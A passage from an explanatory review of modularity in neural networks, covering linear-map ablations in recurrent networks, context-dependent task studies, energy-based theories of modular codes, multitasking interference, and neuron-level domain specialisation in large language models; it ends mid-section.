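Suppose we want to remove B without changing A. If only a rotation is allowed, the best way to remove B completely is to set the second neuron to zero. That leaves (3.6, 0), so A's value becomes 3.6 instead of 3. A sheared map can use $a$ and $b$ themselves as coordinates. Setting $b$ to zero and mapping back then gives (3, 0), which leaves A unchanged. Orthogonal modularity therefore means that functions occupy perpendicular subspaces, while linear modularity means only that the subspaces are separable.

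For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learn $Q$ by asking each block to be *sufficient* for its task. Two simple linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, learn together with $Q$ to produce the correct outputs $y_A$ and $y_B$:

$$\text{total} = E\big(y_A,\ f_A(z_A)\big) + E\big(y_B,\ f_B(z_B)\big) + \lambda\,R(Q)$$

Training minimizes this total. $E$ measures the error on a task, and the last term keeps $Q$ within its family. The formula does not require $z_A$ to be useless for task B, or the network itself to use $z_A$.

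The ablation checks both of these things. At every time step of a trial, the program converts the activity to $z$, sets one block to zero, converts back with $Q^{-1}$ and lets the network continue. The score is a double-dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(S_A, S_B) - \max(C_A, C_B),\ 0\big)$$

$S_A$ is the loss of accuracy on task A when A's block is missing, and $C_A$ is the collateral loss on A when B's block is missing. $S_B$ and $C_B$ are defined the same way for task B. The index uses the smaller of $S_A$ and $S_B$ and the larger of $C_A$ and $C_B$, so a large effect from one lesion cannot make up for the failure of the other.

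Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks like Yang's, and both the softplus and the tanh versions got more than 95% of trials right on every task. For the unrelated pair, Anti and DM1, they obtained these values:

| How the activity is divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

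A search for a better assignment of units raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. Judged by its single neurons, the tanh network has no modules for these tasks, but it has directions whose removal impairs one task much more than the other. Random responses would still be right about a fifth of the time, so 0.73 is close to the largest value one could expect, and 0.47 is a substantial but incomplete separation.

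The softplus score falls from 0.73 to 0.70 when the map becomes more flexible, even though the larger family contains the smaller one. This can happen because training rewards sufficiency, while the index measures something else. During training, the program also saved the version of $Q$ with the best rough estimate of dissociation. That estimate was computed without running the damaged network, so it may not agree with the real ablation.

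### Motion and colour

The result was clearer in a second set of ten tanh networks, because even rotation failed to raise the index. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal indicated which to report. With permutations and orthogonal maps, the index stayed near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, but with a linear map it reached about 0.28 at 15 dimensions per block.

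| Part removed | Correct when reporting motion | Correct when reporting colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The averages in this table give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is fairly high, since the index can hardly exceed 0.37. Each trial has only two possible answers, so a network that can no longer detect motion at all still gets half the trials right by guessing.

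In the last row, removing the residual, which belongs to neither task, lowers performance on both by about 15 points. Motion and colour therefore have separate parts but also depend on a shared part, which amounts to graded overlap between their subspaces.

### Whether the map finds a division or makes one

Because $Q$ has 65,536 adjustable numbers and was trained to find a separation, it might find one in any representation.

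*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any algorithm perfectly to any neural network. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. The fitted maps also worked on new data, so testing on held-out examples does not establish that a network uses the algorithm. The remedy is to restrict the map, for example to a linear one if there is reason to think the network represents information linearly.

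Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, and they tested whether even these could create a spurious dissociation. For each of their ten motion-and-colour networks, they generated 100 maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one but in random orientations. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in this comparison. Refitting the maps after shuffling the correct answers gave 0.010. So the flexibility of the maps does not produce the dissociation by itself.

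The 11-task networks failed to separate related tasks. DM1 shares the comparison step with both its delayed version and its context-dependent version. For these pairs, the best index over all the sizes and stretching limits tried was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The values of 0.70 and 0.47 for Anti and DM1 are also the best over all settings, so they are somewhat optimistic, but the comparison is fair because the related pairs had the same advantage. Driscoll's shared motifs predict this failure, since removing a common step harms every task that uses it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar gradation in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which presented options in sequence and so required working memory, used a nearly perpendicular one.

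Ablation can test whether a network needs the information along a particular direction, which decoding cannot. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues also used an older method to find the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for colour. These directions were nearly perpendicular and predicted their variables well, accounting for about 77% of the variance. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network could manage without the information there.

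The ablations of whole blocks used 500 new trials per task, separate from those used to fit $Q$. They show that the network depends on the motion block when it reports motion and hardly needs it when it reports colour. This dependence is causal, regardless of how the block was identified.

Such an intervention can also mislead in a subtler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a fitted direction can combine two unrelated ones. One carries information that no later part of the network reads, and the other could change the output but is normally idle. Suppose the unread coordinate is 1 for one input and −1 for another, and the idle coordinate is 0 for both. Copying the activity along the diagonal between these coordinates from the first input to the second changes the second input's state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because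 the idle coordinate is now 1, although the network did not use that coordinate for either input. Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

Setting a direction to zero has the same weakness. Removing the diagonal turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which also disturbs the idle coordinate. Random maps and shuffled answers do not rule this out. The risk is probably smaller for Saha's networks, because $Q$ learned only to make the answers readable, while the method that misled in the language model searched directly for directions that change the output. Accidental disturbances would also have to harm each task while sparing the other. Useful further checks would be to replace a block with its values from other trials instead of with zeros, and to trace which later connections use it.

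### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues extend the claim to large pretrained models, with a different training signal and a weaker test. For vision, they redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of 800 paintings. They then adjusted $Q$ so that pictures of the same scene lie close together in one block (content) and pictures in the same style lie close together in another. For language, they adjusted $Q$ so that one block brings together sentences with the same meaning and the other brings together sentences with the same grammatical form.

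The test uses nearest-neighbour retrieval. Each of 10,000 new pictures has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The style ratio is the share of a picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block that match its style, divided by the same share in the content block. The content ratio is the share that match its content in the content block, divided by the same share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, the grammar score is 0 if the single nearest neighbour is the sentence with matching grammar equally often in both blocks, and 1 if this happens only in the grammar block. The meaning score is defined the same way for the meaning block and the sentence with matching meaning. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image-recognition network, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

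| Map | Swin-Base, style ratio | Swin-Base, content ratio | GPT-2 XL, grammar score | GPT-2 XL, meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

As in the tanh networks, individual neurons showed no separation, but a linear map separated style from content clearly. Most of the other vision models behaved similarly, but no map separated style from content well in the ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks. Shuffling the labels brought Swin-Base's ratios back to about 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category.

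These controls show that content and style are separable in the activity, but not that the models keep them apart when using them, which is what a module requires. Retrieval tests whether the information can be read from a block, and the motion and colour directions passed a test of that kind without mattering to how the network worked. Retrieval also measures closeness between pictures or sentences, which is what training adjusted, although the test used new examples.

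The language result has further problems. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words, which makes matching by meaning easier. Their examples of sentences with matching grammar include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". Both contain "through", "their" and "when", so a block could match them partly by these small words. The test also averages activity over all the words in a sentence. GPT-2 never computes this average, because it predicts each next word from the activity at the current one.

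Some evidence from brain activity supports the division. When people looked at photographs, the style block better predicted activity in their early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in the higher areas that recognise objects. For the language areas, the meaning block predicted activity better than the grammar block, but the model's undivided activity did better than either.

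Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the next step. One could remove the content block from a vision model and check whether it can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. In a language model, one could remove the grammar block at every word, as the recurrent experiments did at every time step, and check whether the model makes grammatical mistakes while still writing coherently about its subject.

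## Context-dependent tasks and the structure of the input

In recurrent networks trained on many tasks, the activation function largely determined whether modules lined up with single units. The form of the inputs can also determine whether a network develops specialised groups of units, even when the wiring and training procedure are the same.

### A rule that flips with the context

Neuroscientists call a task context-dependent when the right choice among the same options depends on the purpose. For example, a shopper wants ripe bananas to eat today but green ones to eat later in the week. Such tasks are harder for a neural network than they look.

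Let $r$ be 1 for a ripe banana and −1 for a green one, and let $c$ be 1 if the banana is needed today and −1 if it is needed later. An output unit that reads these two numbers directly computes $w_r r + w_c c + b$, and a positive total means "buy". The total should be positive for a ripe banana today and a green one for later. Those two totals add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be positive. The total should not be positive in the other two cases, but those totals also add up to $2b$, so $b$ can't be positive. No choice of weights and bias meets both requirements, so a hidden layer has to combine ripeness and context first.

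Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, distinguish three ways a hidden layer can handle a context-dependent task. With explicit modules, some units are active only when the shopper buys for today and others only when the shopper buys for later, so each group handles one simple rule. Implicit modules are the same arrangement after a rotation, so each context has its own subspace but not its own units. This is the orthogonal level in the hierarchy of Saha and colleagues. In an unstructured representation, units respond to particular combinations of features, and context has no special role.

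An unstructured representation is the most flexible, because a linear readout can learn any yes-or-no division of the stimuli from it. But it needs up to $2^L$ dimensions for $L$ binary variables, which is 512 for nine variables and over a million for twenty. The number of dimensions in a modular representation grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

### Disentangled and unstructured inputs

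Johnston and Fusi used nine binary variables. Three mattered for the decisions, four were irrelevant, and two indicated which of two contexts applied. They varied how the network's 600 input units represented these variables. At one extreme, each variable had its own direction in the input, so the input was low-dimensional, or "disentangled". At the other extreme, every combination of values had its own direction, so the inputs for a small ripe banana and a large ripe banana, both bought today, had nothing in common. They also used blends of the two forms.

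The network had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and 1 to 20 outputs, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the stimulus. Every question had two randomly chosen rules, one for each context. The network had no limit on connections, and its units had no positions in space.

To measure explicit modularity, Johnston and Fusi counted the hidden units whose average activity was above 0.01 in only one context. For implicit modularity, they split the stimuli by context, found the subspace that the activity occupied in each half, and measured the overlap of the two subspaces on a scale from 0 to 1. They then did the same for each of the other variables and compared the results:

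$$s = \max\left(\log \frac{\text{average overlap when split by other variables}}{\text{overlap when split by context}},\ 0\right)$$

If the overlap is 0.1 for context and 0.8 for the other variables, $s$ is about 2.1. An unstructured representation scores 0, because splitting it by any variable gives the same overlap.

| Input | Few questions per context | Many questions per context |
|---|---|---|
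| Disentangled (low-dimensional) | Explicit modules | Explicit modules |
| Unstructured (high-dimensional) | No modules | Implicit modules only |

Whether explicit modules formed depended on the input and hardly at all on the number of questions, and the modules disappeared once the blend passed a critical point. Even in the most modular networks, fewer than half of the hidden units met the strict criterion. Johnston and Fusi used a lenient threshold when they mapped the boundaries between the regimes, counting a network as explicitly modular if more than 5% of its units met this criterion.

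### Why the network divides by context

A network with disentangled inputs has to split the problem into parts that a linear rule can solve, but it doesn't have to split it by context. It could use one group of units for large fruit and another for small fruit, and for some questions this would work. Johnston and Fusi calculated how quickly such alternatives run out. They assumed for simplicity that each rule depends on a single variable. If there are $D$ variables that matter, the chance that splitting by a given one of them still works after one random question is

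$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{D-1}{D}\right)^2 + \frac{D-1}{2D^2}$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one of the two rules uses the splitting variable. The last term is the chance that both rules use the same other variable in the same direction, in which case context makes no difference. With three variables, $p$ is 2/3, so the expected number of alternatives that still work is 2 after one question, about 0.4 after five and about 0.05 after ten. Splitting by context always works, so as questions are added it soon becomes the only option left. In trained networks with disentangled inputs, implicit modularity increased with the number of questions, and the increase was larger when more variables mattered.

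This reasoning doesn't apply to unstructured inputs, where every combination already has its own direction and a linear readout could answer every question without any splitting. Johnston and Fusi suggest that modules still appear because the correct answers have a simple structure tied to context, and the hidden layer takes on that structure as the number of questions grows. The trained networks fit this account. With unstructured inputs, implicit modules appeared sooner when fewer variables mattered, the reverse of the pattern for disentangled inputs, and the required answers show the same reversal.

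When an input blends a disentangled part with an unstructured part, whether explicit modules form depends on which part the network learns from faster. Johnston and Fusi trained some networks on only the disentangled part of a blend and others on only the unstructured part. Explicit modules began to decline at about the blend where networks started to learn faster from the unstructured part. Adding irrelevant variables slowed learning from the unstructured part, and explicit modules then survived in more heavily mixed inputs. As in the competition between Jacobs and Jordan's experts, a small early lead grows until one solution dominates.

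Low dimensionality also seems to matter when the designer builds the modules in. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) and the closely related *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (2026) compare a network with separate parts to a single undivided network as they learn tasks in sequence. With larger starting weights, the hidden activity had many dimensions, and both networks arranged the tasks in much the same way. With small starting weights, the activity had few dimensions, and the divided network arranged tasks by similarity, with similar tasks at moderate angles to each other and dissimilar ones closer to perpendicular. This pattern was weaker in the undivided network. These results concern the dimensionality of the hidden activity, whereas Johnston and Fusi varied that of the input.

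### What each arrangement is good for

Johnston and Fusi tested their trained networks on four kinds of novelty.

| What was new | What helped |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable took a value never seen in training | Disentangled inputs |
| A new question in familiar contexts | Disentangled inputs, and more questions learned before |
| A new context with the same rules as a familiar one | Disentangled inputs |
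| A new context with new random rules | Mixed results |

With unstructured inputs, changing even an irrelevant variable moves every stimulus in a new direction, so the network has nothing familiar to rely on. When a new context uses familiar rules, Johnston and Fusi suspect that the network reuses the subspace it already has for the familiar context, but they did not trace this in detail.

The last row only partly supports Johnston and Fusi's claim that non-modular networks learn unrelated tasks faster. In a direct comparison, a network with fully unstructured inputs learned the unrelated context faster than one with disentangled inputs. Across the whole range of networks, however, lower-dimensional inputs and fewer previously learned questions tended to speed up learning. Johnston and Fusi plot the learning speeds but do not state an average difference, so the direction of these effects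 is clearer than their size.

It is also hard to tell whether modules produced the advantages. The networks with explicit modules were the ones with disentangled inputs, and such inputs may make new learning easier whatever the hidden layer does with them. Networks that formed implicit modules from unstructured inputs did not learn as quickly in related contexts. An ablation would help, as would comparing networks with and without modules on the same inputs.

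The number of questions has a clearer effect. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) proved that a network that answers enough questions optimally must represent the underlying variables in a form that a linear readout can recover. Suppose a stimulus is a point on a plane and each question asks which side of a line it lies on. If the observations are noisy, the best answer is a probability that depends on the point's distance from the line. The distances from two non-parallel lines determine the point's position. Without noise, the answers would all be 0 or 1 and would not reveal the distances.

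In general the proof needs at least as many questions as variables, and with many more, the variables end up in perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on two variables and fitted a linear readout to three quarters of the plane. It predicted positions in the remaining quarter almost as well as in the region used for fitting, with a median $r^2$ of 0.96 against 0.97. These tasks had no contexts, and single units still responded to mixtures of variables.

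Johnston and Fusi revised their paper in January 2026 under the title *When and why modular representations emerge*. The revision extends the argument from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour in general, and adds that modular networks learn and generalise quickly when they must produce new kinds of output. It keeps the claim that non-modular networks learn unrelated tasks faster.

Recordings from animals suggest that modules are more likely to be found in subspaces of neural activity than in groups of neurons. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang, Fusi and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the cortex and found that neurons rarely fall into distinct functional groups. This roughly matches the simulations if most regions receive high-dimensional input. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako,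 Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare a stimulus with a remembered one and report the answer after a delay. The mice had subspaces of activity specialised for processing stimuli and for holding memories, and reused them for new stimuli and different types of memory within the task.

### Variables that reach their extremes together

A unit that responds to ripeness and is active only for today's shopping depends on two variables, context and ripeness, and belongs to one of Johnston and Fusi's explicit modules. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues count a unit as modular only if it depends on a single variable, so they would call this one mixed. They worked out which data lead a network to give each variable its own units.

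Their network encodes a list of variables $s$ in activations $z$ and has to recover the variables exactly. Two biological constraints apply. Activations cannot be negative, because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, and the network should use as little energy as possible:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}\,s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

$$\text{minimise}\quad \big\langle \lVert z\rVert^2\big\rangle + \lambda\big(\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\big)$$

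The angle brackets mean the average over the data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The solution depends on the baseline $b_{\text{in}}$. Each neuron's baseline must be high enough to keep its activation nonnegative for every input in the data, and a higher baseline uses more energy.

Two neurons can encode two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that each range from −1 to 1, in either a separate or a mixed code. In the separate code, $z_1 = s_1 + 1$ and $z_2 = s_2 + 1$. The mixed code rotates this by 45 degrees, so that $z_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2 + b$ and $z_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2 + b$, with $b$ as low as the data allow. A later layer can read the variables exactly from either code with the same weight penalty, so the comparison between the codes depends only on activity.

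Suppose first that the data contain the four combinations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often. In the separate code, each neuron is at 0 half the time and at 2 the other half, so its average squared activity is 2 and the total for both neurons is 4. In the mixed code, $s_1+s_2$ can fall to −2, so the baseline has to be $\sqrt2$ and the total is 6, which is higher than for the separate code.

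If the combinations are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the two variables are never at an extreme together. The separate code still needs baselines of 1 and uses 3 units of energy. But $s_1+s_2$ never falls below −1, so the mixed code needs a baseline of only $1/\sqrt2$ and uses 2 units.

| Combinations in the data | Correlation | Energy, separate code | Energy, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
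| All four corners, equally often | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Never both at an extreme | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All four corners, but the variables agree 80% of the time | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |

The last two rows show why statistical independence is the wrong criterion for predicting which code is more efficient. In the second row, the mixed code is more efficient even though the variables are uncorrelated. In the third, the variables are strongly correlated, but the separate code is more efficient because both variables still sometimes reach their lowest values together, and the mixed neurons have to accommodate that.

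Dorrell and colleagues proved the general condition. First shift each variable so that its average is zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is the extreme nearer to zero. The best code is modular if and only if, for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more variables,

$$\Big(\min_{\text{data}} \sum_j w_j s_j\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_{\text{data}} s_j\Big)^2$$

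The first term is the squared baseline that a mixed neuron would need, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared baselines of separate neurons. The middle term corrects for correlations. If any mixture violates the inequality, the best code is at least partly mixed. The weight penalty, $\lambda$, does not appear in the inequality.

For two variables, the data determine an ellipse that just reaches the nearer extreme of each variable, and the code is modular if the outline of the data encloses this ellipse. In the first row of the table, the ellipse is a circle that fits inside a square. In the second row, the data form a diamond, and the circle extends past its sides. If the data include every combination of the variables' extreme values, the outline is a rectangle that always encloses the ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues call such variables range independent. In one of their examples,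 removing a single data point changed the best code from modular to mixed.

A combination that occurs once in a million inputs counts as much as a common one because the network must recover every input exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some errors, the networks ignored very rare combinations.

### Tests in trained networks and in the entorhinal cortex

The proof covers linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear ones to test whether the pattern holds. One task simplified the shape-and-position problem. A single pixel lights up in an image made of nine regions, and the network outputs which region it is in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). With all combinations equally likely, what and where used separate hidden units when activity and weights were penalized, but not without the penalties. Bullinaria's fastest-learning networks on the original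 problem shared every hidden unit, but he selected for quick learning, not low energy.

Dorrell and colleagues then removed combinations at the corners of the range, such as the lowest "what" with the lowest "where", and the units became heavily mixed. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect. When they correlated the two variables but kept every corner, the units mixed much less than when they removed corners to create the same statistical dependence. They found similar results in a network that reproduced its inputs and in an image model.

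Recurrent networks showed the same result. When a network had to produce the two signals $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$, it mixed them. The second signal is at its maximum whenever the first is at its minimum, so they are never both −1, and one corner of their joint range is missing. When the ratio of the two frequencies was irrational, the signals eventually came close to every combination of values, and the network represented them in separate neurons.

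The theory may also resolve a disagreement between two 2019 recording studies of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of a regular lattice of places. Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards places where the animal received rewards, so the cells encoded both position and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice, but the cells still encoded only position.

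In Boccara's experiment the possible reward sites stayed fixed for the day, so many combinations of position and reward could not occur. Butler's animals also had periods of foraging for randomly placed rewards, so every combination could occur, although some places were much more likely to have rewards. Position and reward were dependent in both experiments, so an explanation based on statistical independence fails.

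To test this, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case they mixed the two. This result matches both studies, but the theory explained them after the fact. New recordings designed around the range of the variables would be a stronger test.

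Measurements of single-unit selectivity can mislead when the experimenter doesn't know every variable the network encodes. Dorrell and colleagues also trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to a mixture of those two.

### Doing two things at once

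Sharing has another drawback when a system has to act on two inputs at the same time. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from 1975 in which people typed a text they could see while repeating aloud a text they could hear. They managed this with a little practice, but typing what they heard while reading aloud what they saw remained nearly impossible even after long practice. The inputs and responses were the same in both conditions. The second was probably harder because both tasks needed the same internal representations of spelling and sound for different purposes.

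Musslick and colleagues show how this happens in a small network. Its input is a word printed in coloured ink, and it can respond to either the colour or the word, by speaking or by pressing a button, giving four tasks. In the shared design, one set of hidden units represents the colour, another represents the word, and each set connects to both kinds of response. This takes 4 hidden units and 8 connections from them to the outputs. The separate design, in which each task has its own hidden units, takes 8 hidden units and 16 connections.

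Suppose the network has to say the colour while pressing the button for the word. These tasks share no input or output, but in the shared design the active word units also connect to speech, which is switched on for naming the colour, so the word interferes with the spoken answer. In the separate design, the word units for button-pressing do not connect to speech, so the network can do both tasks at once.

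Sharing hidden units limits how many tasks a network can do at once. Eight kinds of input and eight kinds of response give 64 possible tasks. If every task that uses a given input shares one set of hidden units, the network can do only one task at a time without interference. With 64 separate sets, it can do eight. Musslick and colleagues counted the tasks that could run together in every possible network up to this size with evenly spread sharing, and found that modest sharing drastically reduced the number.

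Larger networks hardly helped in earlier simulations by Feng and colleagues (2014). With up to 1,000 pathways and 20% overlap between them, the best strategy in one model was to run fewer than 14 at once, whatever the size of the network. Musslick and colleagues argue that this is why people can do so few demanding things at once. In their view, the limit arises because mental control restricts us to one task to prevent collisions between pathways, not because control is in short supply.

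Sharing speeds up learning, which may outweigh this drawback. Musslick and colleagues trained networks on nine tasks, one at a time, and varied how many input features the tasks within each group of three had in common. More overlap in the inputs led to more similar hidden representations and faster learning, especially at the highest levels of overlap. The speedup was modest, since all the networks learned within about 110 to 150 training iterations. When the networks then had to do two tasks at once, which they had never practised, accuracy fell from about 61% to about 50% as the overlap grew.

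Johnston and Fusi's modular networks learned faster, but their speed in related contexts probably also comes from sharing, since a new context can use a module that an old one has already trained. Modules separate the contexts whose rules conflict and leave each rule available for any later context that needs it. Johnston and Fusi's networks also never had to handle two contexts at once, so the drawback Musslick and colleagues measured did not arise.

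People can partly escape the limit with practice. Musslick and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Garner and Dux (2015), in which people who practised two tasks, separately and together, developed more distinct patterns of brain activity for them than a control group that practised visual search. The study doesn't show whether the separation came from doing the tasks together or simply from doing them more.

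## Language and reasoning inside large language models

Experimenters chose and labelled the tasks that the small recurrent networks learned. A large language model trains on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. It still learns to conjugate verbs, add numbers and work out how a character in a story feels. Nobody marks the boundaries between these skills, so any modules for them must emerge.

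The human brain can be a guide to which modules to look for in a language model. Imaging studies have found a language network that responds to sentences much more than to arithmetic or music. A "multiple demand" network handles hard problems such as maths and logic, a "theory of mind" network handles reasoning about other people's thoughts, and a fourth handles reasoning about how physical objects behave. People with damage confined to the language network have serious trouble with language but can largely still calculate and reason. Some neuroscientists dispute how sharp these divisions are.

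Nearly all large language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then passes each token through a wide row of hidden neurons.

### A brain-imaging experiment on language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the Topo-Omni team, tested language models with the standard imaging experiment for finding the brain's language network. The researchers showed each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then ranked the units at the output of every layer by how reliably they were more active for sentences. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

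Setting that 1% of units to zero ruined the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When a random 1% was set to zero instead, it still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks in all ten models.

The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find multiple demand units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find theory of mind units, they compared stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing the selected units specifically impaired performance on maths problems in only three of ten models and on questions about beliefs in only four. The models had at most 13 billion parameters and the theory of mind comparison used only ten stories of each kind, so larger models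 or better stimuli might have given a clearer answer.

Even the language result is only a single dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, because it can't process the question.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise a more basic objection. A few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours', and disturbing them breaks the whole model. The ablation may have hit those units, and the random control doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier. The ranking does account for each unit's variability, so a unit can't reach the top through size alone. Still, "foolfoolfool" looks more like the output of a broken model than the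 speech of a patient who has lost grammar.

### Attribution patching

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that avoids zeros to look for the neurons that determine a particular answer. Each of their 46 tasks consists of minimal pairs, nearly identical inputs with different correct continuations, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is".

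The direct way to find the neurons responsible is to run the model on the first sentence, replace one neuron's activation with the value it had on the second, and see how far the model's preference for "are" falls. A model with two million neurons would need two million such runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all of them at once. It runs both sentences and records every hidden neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. It then takes the difference $L$ between the model's scores for "are" and "is" and works backwards through the network, as in training, to find how much $L$ would change if each neuron's activation rose slightly. The score of neuron $i$ is the product of the two quantities:

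$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and $L$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores 0 if it either has no effect on the answer or is equally active for both sentences.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all pairs and kept the top-scoring 0.1% of the model's neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The score is an approximation, because it assumes that a large change in activation has the same effect per unit as a tiny one, so they then tested the selected neurons with real replacements.

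### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Eight of the tasks tested language, including several kinds of grammatical agreement, the plurals of invented words, and word categories. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across the domains, so a difference in difficulty probably does not explain the results.

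The lists of neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. For each pair, they ran the model on the second task but gave the neurons selected for the first task the values they would have had on the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 when they did not.

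| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker, and its two ablation comparisons were not statistically significant. Formal reasoning also weighs heavily in the headline averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the within-domain overlap is about 11.4% and the loss about 19 points, still far above the cross-domain figures.

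The pattern appeared in every model separately. Overlap within domains ranged from 11.1% to 14.2%, and overlap across domains from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is one example, and it involved a much longer list of neurons, but the errors resemble a patient's more than "foolfoolfool" does.

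### How much the domains share

The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is 30 to 60 times what chance would give. Two random lists that each hold 0.1% of a model's neurons would have an expected overlap of about 0.05%, or about 0.1% if only half the neurons have positive scores and can make the lists. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for one of their diagrams, but the 12.9% and 3.0% are raw values.

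In a model with two million neurons, each list would contain 2,000 of them. Two tasks from the same domain would share about 460 neurons, two tasks from different domains about 120, and two random lists about 2. The overlap is graded, with specialisation on top of a shared part. Language is the most separate domain, but its 1.0% overlap is still at least ten times chance.

The length of the lists changes the picture too. The accuracy figures below come from Qwen2.5-32B and average the four domains equally.

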